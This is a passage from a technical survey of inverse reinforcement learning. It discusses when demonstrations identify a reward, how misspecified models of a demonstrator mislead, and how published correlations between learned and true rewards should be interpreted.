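A known deadline can help identify the reward, as a second environment can. The expert's choice on the last step before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and any terminal reward, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Comparing early and late choices therefore helps to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues, who extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, show that this comparison determines the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the terminal reward is known and the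 possible routes are varied enough.

Another remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on the state alone. The true corridor reward fits this restriction, because it gives 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for reaching anywhere else. The shaped reward does not, because it subtracts 0, 1 or 2 for reaching the outside, depending on the door.

A reward can be ambiguous even if it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them from the same state by choosing different actions. In a deterministic world, the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. Suppose every action taken by day leads to a night state and every action taken by night leads to a day state. Then no day state is linked to a night state. Adding c to the reward of every day state and subtracting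 c/γ from that of every night state doesn't change the expert's behavior, so one cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the expert prefers day or night.

The restriction to state-only rewards also has to be true of the expert. It is false for an expert who dislikes the effort of certain actions, because that expert's reward depends on the action as well as the state. This mistake is sometimes detectable, because a state-only reward has far fewer free parameters than a policy, so most policies do not match any state-only reward exactly.

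Cao and colleagues' results all assume that the expert takes every action at least occasionally, because the expert's mistakes show how bad the alternatives are. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, give an example of an expert who always takes the best of three actions. A learned reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two explains this behavior perfectly, even if one of those two is far worse than the other.

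They propose adding weaker demonstrators, ranked by skill, and finding a reward that separates the ranks as widely as possible. They tested this on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were better than odd rows but the optimal policy did not reveal the difference. The resulting policies performed at least 20% better than those of an algorithm that learned from the expert alone. The evidence is thin, since the grid is a toy problem and the paper is a rejected 2011 submission that Castro later posted almost unchanged.

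### A demonstrator driven by habit

So far the expert has chosen exactly as the model assumes. Now suppose the trajectories A, B and C, again with true returns of 2, 1 and 0, are three roads to work. The driver would be better off on A, a new motorway, but most often takes C, the old road, out of habit. In ten demonstrations the driver takes A twice, B three times and C five times.

| Reward model | Learned returns of A, B, C | Mean log-likelihood | True return of its top choice |
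|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2, 1, 0 | −1.708 | 2 |
| True reward, reversed | 0, 1, 2 | −1.108 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | −1.099 | No top choice |
| Closest fit | 0, 0.41, 0.92 | −1.030 | 0 |

The true reward has the lowest likelihood of the four. The best-fitting reward reaches the maximum likelihood by ranking C, the worst road, first.

For the earlier expert, who split 6, 3, 1, a low likelihood could mean that a reward had the right ranking but the wrong scale. Rescaling does not help with the driver, whose mean true return of 0.7 is below the 1.0 earned by choosing at random. The true reward multiplied by any positive number therefore has a lower likelihood than a reward of zero.

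More data would make a Bayesian analyst steadily more certain of the wrong reward. The closest-fitting reward gains about 0.68 nats per demonstration over the true one, so after ten demonstrations it makes the data about 880 times as probable. Held-out demonstrations are also more probable under it, because they come from the same habit.

This is consistent with the bounds on true return. The closest fit's soft policy copies the driver and earns the same 0.7. But a policy trained to maximise the learned reward always takes C and earns 0.

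### Inferring goals and irrationality together

The obvious response is to include the habit in the model. Suppose the probability of each road is proportional to exp(learned return + habit bonus), where the bonus represents the effect of routine. The following combinations all reproduce the driver's 2, 3, 5 split exactly and reach the ceiling of −1.030.

| Explanation | Returns of A, B, C | Habit bonuses of A, B, C |
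|---|---|---|
| The driver prefers A but has a strong habit | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1.41, 2.92 |
| The driver prefers C and has no habit | 0, 0.41, 0.92 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The driver strongly prefers C but resists it | 0, 1, 2 | 0, −0.59, −1.08 |
| The driver has no preference and acts on habit alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.41, 0.92 |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward, whatever the behaviour. In the paper, a planner is the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour.

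They describe this result as trivial. Their more surprising result concerns simplicity, the usual way of choosing between explanations that fit equally well. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour also contains a program for the behaviour, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But some absurd pairs have programs that are barely longer than that. One such pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and uses a planner that maximises immediate reward.

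Simplicity also fails to rule out the opposite goal. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets barely longer. For example, a chess player who keeps losing could be trying to win but playing badly, or could be skilfully losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue this informally and state it as a conjecture. The rest of their argument depends on the choice of programming language, though only an odd language would need much code to reverse a sign.

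Demonstrations from more environments may not help, because a planner can be biased differently in each. This is consistent with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which assumes that the analyst already knows how the expert chooses. Every reward fits the demonstrations if the analyst leaves the choice rule open. The demonstrations can determine the reward once the analyst fixes a rule, but that rule may be wrong.

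People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and that IRL needs similar assumptions.

### Which mistakes about the demonstrator are tolerable

Every model of human choice is at least somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors do damage. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the three most common models. The table describes demonstrators who differ from the assumed model but still lead to a correct result, given unlimited data.

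| Assumed way of choosing | Ranking of all policies stays correct | Optimal policies stay correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimally | No error allowed | No error allowed |
| In proportion to exp(hard value × a constant) | Only the constant may be wrong | The demonstrator must take the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only the weight on randomness may be wrong | No simple description |

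The hard-value model in the middle row can identify the best action even when it misranks the others. If A, B and C are single actions and a demonstrator chooses them in the ratio 5:1:4, the model wrongly ranks C above B but still puts A first. The habitual driver fails the condition because A is the driver's least frequent choice.

The maximum-entropy model can infer the wrong optimal policy even when the demonstrator usually takes the best action. Suppose a junction leads either to ten equally good roads, each with a true return of 1, or to a single road with a return of 0.9. A demonstrator turns towards the ten roads 60% of the time and then picks one at random, so each of the ten is taken 6% of the time and the single road 40% of the time. Because the model compares whole routes, it gives the single road a return 1.9 higher than any of the ten and wrongly makes it the best choice.

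The 2022 paper also showed that the discount factor and the dynamics must be exactly right to guarantee the correct optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct ones to give a similar reward, but left the question open. Their 2024 paper shows that the reward is not always similar.

To measure how far a wrong reward is from the right one, they first replace each with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution. They then scale both to length one and halve the Euclidean distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 is the maximum. They criticise a 2022 analysis by Hong and colleagues for using the plain Euclidean distance, which can be large between a reward and three times that reward, but small between a reward and its opposite if both are tiny.

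Skalse and Abate prove that, by this measure, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards. In the corridor, for example, potentials of 0, −1000 and −2000 at the three positions give step rewards of −1000, −1000 and 2001. These still add up to 1, so the likelihood is unchanged. But with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 1, the full walk is worth about −28.8, and the best plan is to leave at once. With a discount factor closer to 1, larger potentials have the same effect.

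They also prove that almost identical behaviour can come from very different rewards. This is easiest to see with demonstrators who are nearly indifferent. A driver who chooses routes A, B and C 34%, 33% and 33% of the time seems to prefer A, while one who chooses them 33%, 33% and 34% of the time seems to prefer C. If the demonstrations come from the first driver, the expected log-likelihood under a model of the second is only about 0.0003 nats lower per demonstration than under the correct model. Over a thousand demonstrations, the expected difference is still only 0.3 nats.

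These results describe worst cases that look avoidable. The corridor example needs step rewards a thousand times larger than the true ones, which an algorithm that penalises large rewards would not choose. The two drivers are hard to tell apart because neither has a strong preference between roads. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards may remove some bad cases, provided the true reward is still allowed. The habitual driver example is more worrying in practice, because the wrong reward is small, follows a clear pattern and gives the demonstrations a much higher likelihood than the true reward does.

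### Known biases and priors

If the analyst knows the driver's habit bonuses, the true reward fits perfectly again. Skalse and Abate mention two ways of getting closer to this. One is to write specific biases into the model by hand, as Chan, Critch and Dragan do, and the other is to learn the choice rule from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the data would have to include more than demonstrations, such as knowledge of what the driver wants on some journeys.

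A bias that the analyst understands can make a demonstrator more informative. A perfectly rational driver always takes road A, which shows only that A is the best road. A driver who chooses according to the maximum-entropy model takes A, B and C about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and from these frequencies the analyst can infer that A's return is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's. Short-sightedness can also help, because demonstrations from two people with the same goal but different known discount factors can determine a reward that neither person's demonstrations could determine alone.

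False beliefs are another kind of bias. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so the person likes to see the robot move left. A model that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would assign a large reward to the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a fragment of a trajectory by its rewards plus the value the person expects from its final state. They prove, under two assumptions about the person's preferences, that if such a score matches all the person's choices, its reward part expresses the person's real goal, even if the expected values are wrong.

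This solution relies on asking people to compare fragments, including fragments with different starting states. Shaping changes a fragment's score by an amount that depends only on its starting state, so these comparisons reveal shaping. Demonstrations do not include such comparisons, because an expert chooses what to do from a given starting state but does not choose the state.

When no better data are available, the analyst can use a prior, a judgement about which rewards are plausible before seeing any behaviour. Skalse and Abate consider an analyst who believes the true reward is probably sparse (zero almost everywhere) and whose algorithm returns a sparse reward whenever one fits. If the choice model tolerates the demonstrator's errors for all sparse rewards, the algorithm's probability of success is at least the probability that the true reward is sparse. For instance, if only one transition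 can carry reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters, because it does not affect which policies are optimal.

In the corridor, a prior that favors sparse rewards correctly selects 0, 0, 1 over 1, 1, −1. But if the agent's true reward were 1, 1, −1, the same prior would select the wrong reward, and the likelihood would not change.

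## Measured correlations between learned scores and true reward

Researchers know the true reward in simulated tasks, so they can measure how closely a learned score follows it. They fit the model without the true reward, then compute the correlation between the learned score and the true reward on the same trajectories. In most of the tasks in this section, a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward. The robots include Hopper (a single leg), HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), Ant and Humanoid.

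The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and close to 0 if there is no linear relation. It ignores scale, so the tripled reward from the example with trajectories A, B and C has a correlation of 1 with the true reward, despite its poor likelihood. A correlation therefore helps show whether one model ranks trajectories well, but not whether the better of two models has the higher likelihood.

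### Rewards recovered from Q-values

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) reports some of the highest correlations. Its method recovers rewards from soft Q-values, as described earlier. On Hopper, with 10 demonstrations, the total recovered reward for each episode (one complete run) had a correlation of 0.99 with the total true reward.

The same comparison gave correlations of 0.72 for SQIL, which uses fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and 0.90 for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's.

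Correlations for IQ-Learn on other tasks were 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong. Garg and colleagues do not say whose episodes they scored, but some of the CartPole episodes must have ended early. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls, so the true reward never varies between steps and a correlation over single steps would be undefined. The 0.99 must therefore compare whole episodes, and their total rewards would all be equal if none had ended early.

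This makes the CartPole correlation much less impressive, because the true total is the number of steps. A model that gave every step a reward of 1 would reach a correlation of exactly 1 without learning anything about balancing a pole. Hopper has a milder version of the problem. Its episodes end when the robot falls, so better episodes tend to be longer. Any model that gives mostly positive rewards will therefore give them higher totals. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so this effect does not contribute to its correlation of 0.86.

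The mathematics of IQ-Learn also shows what its reward measures. In the basic version of the method, with the penalty on large rewards that Garg and colleagues use for these tasks, the best reward for a given learner is

reward = 2α × (1 − learner's visits / expert's visits),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and "visits" means how often each of them takes a given action in a given state. The reward is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the expert goes less often. It measures resemblance to the expert, and it correlates with true reward because episodes that resemble the expert's usually earn more. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, this reward would be zero everywhere and there would be no correlation to compute. In practice the method also rewards the learner for acting randomly, which keeps it from copying the expert exactly.

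### Learned reward is not the same as likelihood

In a deterministic task without discounting, the log-probability of a trajectory is its learned return minus V(start), so for trajectories that share a starting state, a correlation for one is also a correlation for the other. Discounting breaks this link if, as is usual, the learned rewards are added up without weights. In IQ-Learn,

learned reward = log p(action) + V(current state) − γ × V(next state).

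The V terms of the later states cancel when γ = 1, as before, but 1% of V remains at every step when γ = 0.99.

Suppose two robots' actions are equally predictable, with an average log-probability of −1. One robot spends its time in states where V is 100, and the other in states where V is 20. The first robot's learned reward per step is −1 + 100 − 99 = 0, while the second's is −1 + 20 − 19.8 = −0.8. After 1000 steps their learned returns differ by 800, but their actions have the same log-likelihood. The correlation of 0.99 on Hopper is for learned reward, so the correlation for likelihood could be quite different.

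### Single steps and whole episodes

*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) introduces IQ-MPC, which combines IQ-Learn's objective with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the effects of actions and lets the agent plan ahead. Like IQ-Learn, IQ-MPC recovers rewards from its Q-values. The paper reports the following correlations between recovered and true rewards on four tasks.

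| Task | IQ-MPC | IQ-Learn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Walker Run | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Quadruped Run | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 for IQ-Learn on a hopping robot, while Li and colleagues report 0.49, even though they gave it 100 demonstrations and Garg and colleagues gave it 10. The tasks come from different benchmarks, so the robots and rewards are not identical. But much of the gap could come from what each paper compared. Li and colleagues seem to have compared single steps, since they describe the spread of points in a plot made from only five trajectories. Their demonstrations all have 500 steps, so differences in length are also unlikely to have raised their correlation.

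Summing rewards over an episode can greatly increase the correlation between learned and true reward, because errors at different steps partly cancel. Suppose the true reward is constant within each 1000-step episode and varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every step. Over single steps, the correlation is about 0.10. Summed over an episode, the true reward has a standard deviation of 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 32, so the correlation rises to 0.95.

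Both correlations are correct, but 0.95 is the relevant figure for ranking complete runs and 0.10 for identifying which moment in a run was good. Shaping can widen the gap further. In the corridor example, the two rewards agreed on every complete trajectory, but their correlation over the steps of the full walk was −1.

A correlation over steps also cannot detect a constant added to every step reward, which matters when episodes differ in length.

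Li and colleagues noticed that the learned rewards on Cheetah Run were more spread out where the true reward was high. They suggest this happens because many different rewards make the expert's trajectories optimal, and the maximum-entropy objective favors one that spreads reward more evenly over those trajectories. Whatever the cause, the wider spread means that the model distinguishes stumbling from running more reliably than it distinguishes good runs from very good ones.

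### Experts alone or all skill levels

A correlation also depends on how much the trajectories differ in quality. If a learned score has a correlation of 0.9 with true return over a mixture of beginners, intermediate agents and experts, then true return explains 81% of the score's variance (the square of the correlation) and the other 19% is noise.

If the standard deviation of true return among the experts alone is a fifth of that in the whole mixture, the variance explained by true return shrinks to a twenty-fifth of 0.81, or 0.0324. The noise variance stays at 0.19. True return then explains 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.19), or about 15% of the variance, and the correlation falls to the square root of that, about 0.38, although the model has not changed. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

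| Correlation over all skill levels | Correlation among experts who vary a fifth as much |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.19 |

The calculation assumes that the amount of noise is the same at every skill level. If there is more noise for good behaviour, as the plot by Li and colleagues suggests for one task, the correlation among experts is even lower.

Range restriction might explain IQ-Learn's low correlation of 0.67 on Pong. The trained agent won by about 19 points on average, with a spread of 2, while margins can range from −21 to 21. If Garg and colleagues computed the correlation from that agent's games, they tested the model on a narrow range of very good play.

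Mixing skill levels can also hide a score's failure to rank episodes within each level. Suppose half of the episodes come from beginners, whose true returns average 0, and half from experts, whose true returns average 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A learned score has the same averages and standard deviations, but ranks the episodes within each group in reverse order. The correlation over all the episodes is still 0.92, because the difference between the groups is much larger than the differences within them.

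A score like this could help filter out beginners' episodes, but using it to choose the best expert episode would select the worst one. GAIL seems particularly prone to this problem because its classifier only has to separate the expert from the learner, not rank the expert's own episodes. The 0.90 correlation that Garg and colleagues found for GAIL on Hopper would be much easier to interpret if they had also reported a correlation for the expert's episodes alone.

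### Choosing reward features by estimated likelihood

Baimukashev and colleagues appear to give a correlation for experts alone. They use the estimated log-probability of each trajectory in place of the unknown reward, which is one of the most direct uses of likelihood as a proxy. They wanted a reward formula short enough for a person to read and edit.

They first record 150 expert trajectories for most tasks (100 for Hopper) from an agent trained on the true reward. The method then has four steps.

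1. **Labels.** Each trajectory gets an estimated log-probability. It is the log-density of the first state plus, for every later step, the log-density of the pair of consecutive states minus the log-density of the earlier state in the pair.
2. **Candidate features.** The candidates are the state variables and their products, up to three at a time. HalfCheetah has 17 state variables, which gives up to 1,139 candidates.
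3. **Selection.** A statistical test measures how well each candidate, summed over a trajectory, predicts the label by itself. The method keeps the highest-scoring candidates.
4. **Weights.** Maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights of the chosen features in 50 rounds, each of which trains a policy on the current reward.

The selection step tests one feature at a time because there are far more candidates than trajectories. A regression on all 1,139 candidates at once could fit 150 labels perfectly by chance. Testing features separately can miss those that matter only in combination, although the last step fits all the chosen weights together.

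The labels themselves are questionable. Subtracting the log-density of the earlier state leaves the log-density of the next state given the current one, so apart from the first state, a label measures how predictable each movement is, not how good or even how common the states are. A robot lying motionless is very predictable, so if the recordings included such a run, it could get a high label.

The density estimate is also likely to be rough, because a pair of HalfCheetah states consists of 34 numbers and the amount of data that kernel density estimation needs grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Baimukashev and colleagues chose this method because they expected it to need less data than a neural network. That may be true, but the estimate could still be inaccurate.

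Some of the labels are not estimated probabilities. To reduce overfitting, Baimukashev and colleagues add trajectories from an agent trained for only 40,000 steps, and give them random labels from the lowest tenth of the expert's range. These labels assume that weak behaviour has low probability. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that some features may have been selected because they separate experts from beginners, not because they track likelihood among experts.

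The features the method chose worked well. The table shows the average true return of policies trained with different sets of features, including random subsets drawn from the same candidates.

| Task | Chosen by the method | All state variables | Chosen by hand | Random subset | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5514 | 4923 | 4991 | −213 | 6806 |
| Walker2d | 3108 | 1157 | 1233 | 46 | 4242 |
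| Hopper | 2110 | 1222 | 975 | 471 | 2901 |
| Ant | 2236 | 1681 | 1095 | −777 | 1970 |

The comparison with random subsets is the most informative because it holds the candidates fixed and changes only the selection. The gap is very large on every task, so the labels must carry some information about what matters. On Ant, the returns of both the method and the expert vary by almost 1000 points, so the method's apparent win over the expert means little. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from estimated likelihood and how much from the low labels for weak trajectories.

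### The correlation of 0.78 on HalfCheetah

Baimukashev and colleagues then compared the final learned reward with the true reward on 150 HalfCheetah trajectories with random starting conditions. The correlation between episode totals was 0.78. According to the figure's caption, the trajectories come from the expert data, so the method seems to have learned from these same demonstrations. It never saw their true rewards, so it could not have fitted them directly.

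If the correlation of 0.78 covers only experts, it could be a stronger result than the 0.86 that Garg and colleagues report for the same robot. The range-restriction calculation, run backwards, converts a correlation of 0.78 among experts to about 0.99 over trajectories that vary five times as much.

A single unusual run can also produce a high Pearson correlation. Suppose the learned reward has zero correlation with the true reward across 149 of the trajectories, but in the last one the robot trips and both rewards are very low. If that run lies 23 standard deviations below the others on both rewards, the overall correlation is 0.78. The expert's test runs averaged 6806 with a spread of 113, so a run with a true return of about 4200 would be that far below the others.

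A rank correlation limits the effect of a single very bad run because it replaces each return with its rank, so the worst run is ranked last however bad it is. In the example with one bad run, the rank correlation would be about 0.02. A scatter plot also makes such a run easy to spot, and Baimukashev and colleagues include one with the coefficient.

They do not report how the log-probabilities correlate with true reward. The 0.78 is for the final reward, after feature selection and 50 rounds of IRL. Weak labels can still produce a strong final correlation if they lead to a usable set of features. The experiment therefore supports likelihood as a rough guide to which features matter, but it doesn't show that more likely trajectories have higher true reward.

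### Reading and editing the reward

The HalfCheetah reward has 12 terms, compared with 609 parameters for the neural-network rewards that Baimukashev and colleagues tested against it. With s0 to s16 standing for the robot's state variables, it is

R = (1.59 − 0.03 s0 + 0.57 s11 − 0.06 s16 + 0.21 s0² + 0.21 s0 s11) s8
 + (0.31 s1 − 0.38 s2 − 0.83 s0 s2) s6
 − 1.24 s9² + 1.03 s10² s5 + 0.57 s1 s3.

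The variable s8 is forward velocity, and the formula uses standardised variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If everything else is at its average, moving one standard deviation faster than average earns 1.59 per step. This matches the true reward, which is based on distance moved forward. Baimukashev and colleagues describe s9 as an angular velocity. The term −1.24 s9² penalises it in either direction, which makes sense for a robot that should run straight ahead.

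Other terms are harder to justify. The true reward includes a penalty for using a lot of torque, and Baimukashev and colleagues interpret the negative weights on s2 and s16 as a counterpart to it. However, the formula multiplies these variables by s6 and s8. When the robot is moving forward, the term −0.06 s16 s8 lowers the reward if a joint turns one way and raises it if the joint turns the other way. A penalty on effort should grow with movement in both directions, as s16² would. The state variables also don't include torque, so the model could only have learned the penalty indirectly.

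To test whether they could edit the reward, Baimukashev and colleagues doubled and halved the weight on forward velocity. The robot's average velocity was 0.12 for the expert, 0.17 with the doubled weight and 0.09 with the halved weight. The changes go in the expected direction, although the velocities in each condition vary by roughly as much as their average. The test shows that the velocity term affects speed as expected, but not that the original weight of 1.59 is right, because doubling the weight would probably make the robot faster whatever the original value was.

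Reading the formula of a learned reward is still valuable because it lets someone distinguish rewards that have the same correlation with true reward. On expert trajectories, for example, a reward for speed can have the same correlation as a reward for a leg position that happens to go with speed.

### Fitted density and forward speed

Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020) test likelihood more directly in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*. They fit a neural network to the density of the expert's states and actions. The version they examined learns the log-density only up to an unknown constant. This avoids calculating the normalising constant and does not affect correlations.

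They generated random test states by drawing each variable uniformly between its lowest and highest values in the demonstrations. For each state, they summed the density over several random actions and plotted the logarithm of the sum against the robot's forward velocity. The density rose with velocity on four of the five robots. For the fifth, Humanoid, they found a similar relation only on states from the demonstrations. They describe the correlation as high but give no coefficient alongside the plots.

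The exception for Humanoid is unsurprising. A Humanoid state consists of 376 numbers, and drawing each at random will almost always produce a posture and motion that no humanoid could have. The network was not trained on anything similar, so its output for these states is unreliable.

Kim and colleagues explain the general pattern by saying that the expert tries to keep its velocity high, so high velocities are common in the demonstrations. But by this logic the density should peak at the expert's usual speed, not at the best possible speed. Suppose an expert usually runs at about 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the log-density is −(speed − 10)²/2 plus a constant. The correlation between log-density and speed is then 0.93 over speeds spread evenly from 0 to 12, but zero over the expert's usual speeds, which lie symmetrically around 10.

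The test by Kim and colleagues covers the wide range of speeds. The demonstrations include slow moments, such as the start of a run, and the random test states never exceed the expert's top speed. Most of the range therefore lies below the usual speed, where higher density means higher reward. If the density fell again above the usual speed, the measured correlation would barely change.

### Why the most typical demonstration need not be the best

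A density over speeds gives low scores to all unusual behaviour, whether good or bad. Suppose a racing driver completes most laps in about 60 seconds, one lap in 57 and one in 63. The last two are equally far from the usual time, so a smooth density gives them about the same low score. An analyst who used that score to pick the best demonstrations would discard the fastest lap along with the slowest.

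This can happen even with an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model exactly. Suppose a driver can take a coastal road with a return of 2 or any of 100 routes through town, each with a return of 0. The coastal road is about 7.4 times as probable as any single town route, but the driver still goes through town 93% of the time because there are so many town routes. A density fitted to the driver's positions would be high in the town and low on the coast, whereas the likelihood under the true reward correctly ranks the coastal road first.

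Typical behaviour is the best behaviour when the expert's mistakes scatter evenly around the right choice. An archer who aims at the centre of a target may rarely hit it, but if the arrows miss equally in all directions, they are densest there. Copying only the most typical behaviour then removes the mistakes, and the imitator can outperform the expert. This fails if the mistakes tend in one direction, as when a driver takes the old road out of habit.

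Kim and colleagues found that some imitators did better than the expert. Their method trains a policy on the fitted log-density and adds a bonus for visiting varied states. When they made the bonus very small, the HalfCheetah imitator earned an average return of 5697, compared with 4142 for the expert. The Walker and Humanoid imitators also earned slightly more than their experts, while those for Hopper and Ant earned slightly less. On HalfCheetah, a larger bonus reduced the imitator's return to 4511 but made its actions more like the expert's.

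Kim and colleagues attribute the extra reward to the imitator concentrating on the expert's most typical trajectories. That doesn't easily explain the size of the gain on HalfCheetah, where they list the expert's return as 4142 ± 132. If 132 is the spread between episodes, the imitator's average is about 12 standard deviations above the expert's, so no typical expert episode comes close to it. Perhaps the most typical moments within an episode were much faster than the average moment, and the imitator strung them together. Or perhaps the fitted density kept rising beyond the speeds the expert normally reached, and this error happened to increase the reward.

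### Demonstrations compared with other kinds of feedback

The correlations so far come from methods that learn only from demonstrations, so they don't show whether another source of information would do better. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six sources on the same tasks:

- ratings of short segments of behaviour
- comparisons between two segments
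- demonstrations
- corrections, which are improved versions of a segment
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

They simulated all the feedback. They recorded segments of up to 50 steps at 20 stages of several agents' training, so the data cover a wide range of skill, and produced 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback. They then trained a separate reward model on each kind and measured its correlation with the true reward on other data. On the simulated robots, most kinds of feedback led to a high correlation, but demonstrations and corrections did not.

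This result is relevant to likelihood because of how Metz and colleagues learn from demonstrations. They pair each demonstration with a segment of random behaviour and train the model to make the demonstration the more probable choice:

p(demonstration) = exp(its learned return) / (exp(its learned return) + exp(random segment's learned return)).

This is the maximum-entropy formula with a normalising constant that covers only two trajectories. The model therefore maximises the likelihood of each demonstration against a single alternative that is very easy to tell apart from it. It can reach a high likelihood by giving high rewards to competent-looking behaviour and low rewards to random-looking behaviour, without learning to rank the behaviour in between. The recorded segments include plenty of this intermediate behaviour, which would explain the low correlation.

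Metz and colleagues give a related explanation, which is that demonstrations and corrections come from an expert policy, while the other kinds of feedback come directly from the true reward. A simulated rating is the segment's true return sorted into one of ten bins, so a model trained on ratings is trained almost directly on the true reward. Real people would give much less accurate ratings, so the gap between demonstrations and the other sources would probably be smaller with human feedback. The experiments with noise are consistent with this. When errors were added to the feedback on HalfCheetah and Walker, the correlations for ratings and comparisons dropped considerably, while those for demonstrations started lower but changed less.

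Across tasks and kinds of feedback, Metz and colleagues found only a weak relation between a reward model's correlation with the true reward and the true return of the policy it produced. On Humanoid, correlations were lower than for the other robots, but agents trained on the learned rewards came close to the expert, especially when the rewards were learned from demonstrations. On Ant, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the agents trained on them did poorly.

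They take this to mean that different reward functions can be equally effective, as happens with reward shaping. Shaping cannot explain the result on Ant, where the correlation was high but the policy was poor. One possible reason is that the correlation is measured only on recorded behaviour, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever behaviour has the highest learned reward.

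## Choosing among fitted models by their likelihood

The correlations in the previous section measure how well a single reward model ranks trajectories. An analyst often has to choose among many models fitted with different algorithms, settings or random starting points, and usually picks the one with the highest held-out likelihood.

This rule can require a lot of data. In the example with trajectories A, B and C, the true reward scored about 0.01 nats higher per fresh demonstration than the closest fit. But the gap on a single demonstration depends on which trajectory the expert takes, and its standard deviation is about 0.13 nats, so it takes more than 800 held-out demonstrations for the expected gap to be twice its sampling error. Those two models have the same top choice, so picking the wrong one would do little harm, but other models with almost equal likelihoods can earn very different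 returns.

### Reward models

Ratia and colleagues compared maximum-likelihood IRL with two other methods of fitting the reward. Policy matching minimises the squared difference between the expert's action frequencies and the model's. The multiplicative weights algorithm (MWAL) is designed to match the expert's average features. All three methods used features given in advance and fitted only the weights.

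The hardest test was a sailing problem, in which a boat must reach a goal quickly while the wind changes at random. Most components of the reward are penalties between 1 and 4, but the penalty for sailing straight into the wind is 100,000. The table shows averages over ten runs, each with 5120 demonstrations. The expert's true return was −11.76.

| Method | True return of the learned policy | States where it picks the expert's action |
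|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 93.87% |
| Policy matching | −1630.48 | 90.90% |
| MWAL | −15,440.31 | 83.87% |

Policy matching with a faster approximation of the gradient agreed with the expert in 93.91% of states, slightly more than maximum likelihood in the table, but its return was still only −416.44. Ratia and colleagues traced most of the losses to a small number of moves into the wind. If we ignore discounting, an average loss of about 405 corresponds to roughly one such move every 250 voyages.

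Agreement with the expert is a poor guide here because it counts harmless and disastrous differences equally. Likelihood has a similar weakness. If a model gives a probability of 0.4% to a disastrous move that the expert never makes in a given state, it loses only about 0.004 nats of log-likelihood each time the expert passes through that state.

Maximum likelihood still did best in this study, but the conditions favored it. The expert was optimal, and the candidates included the true reward because they used the same features. The study also compares three training methods rather than ranking fitted rewards by likelihood. It gives no likelihoods for the rewards that policy matching and MWAL found, so we can't tell whether a held-out likelihood test would have rejected them.

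Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, use likelihood to choose between fits of the same method. Their algorithm updates a reward function after each observed action, so a household robot, for example, can learn a person's habits without storing a long recording. Because the updates can get stuck at a poor local optimum, the algorithm runs from 30 random starts in parallel and, after each observation, outputs the reward function with the highest likelihood.

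Li and Burdick tested choosing by likelihood on two simulated grid worlds, with 150,000 observed actions in each. The correlation between the chosen reward and the true reward rose as observations accumulated. This does not show that choosing by likelihood worked, because all 30 candidates were being fitted to the same observations and would probably have improved anyway. Showing that it worked would require comparing the chosen reward with the other 29, but Li and Burdick report only the chosen reward's correlation.

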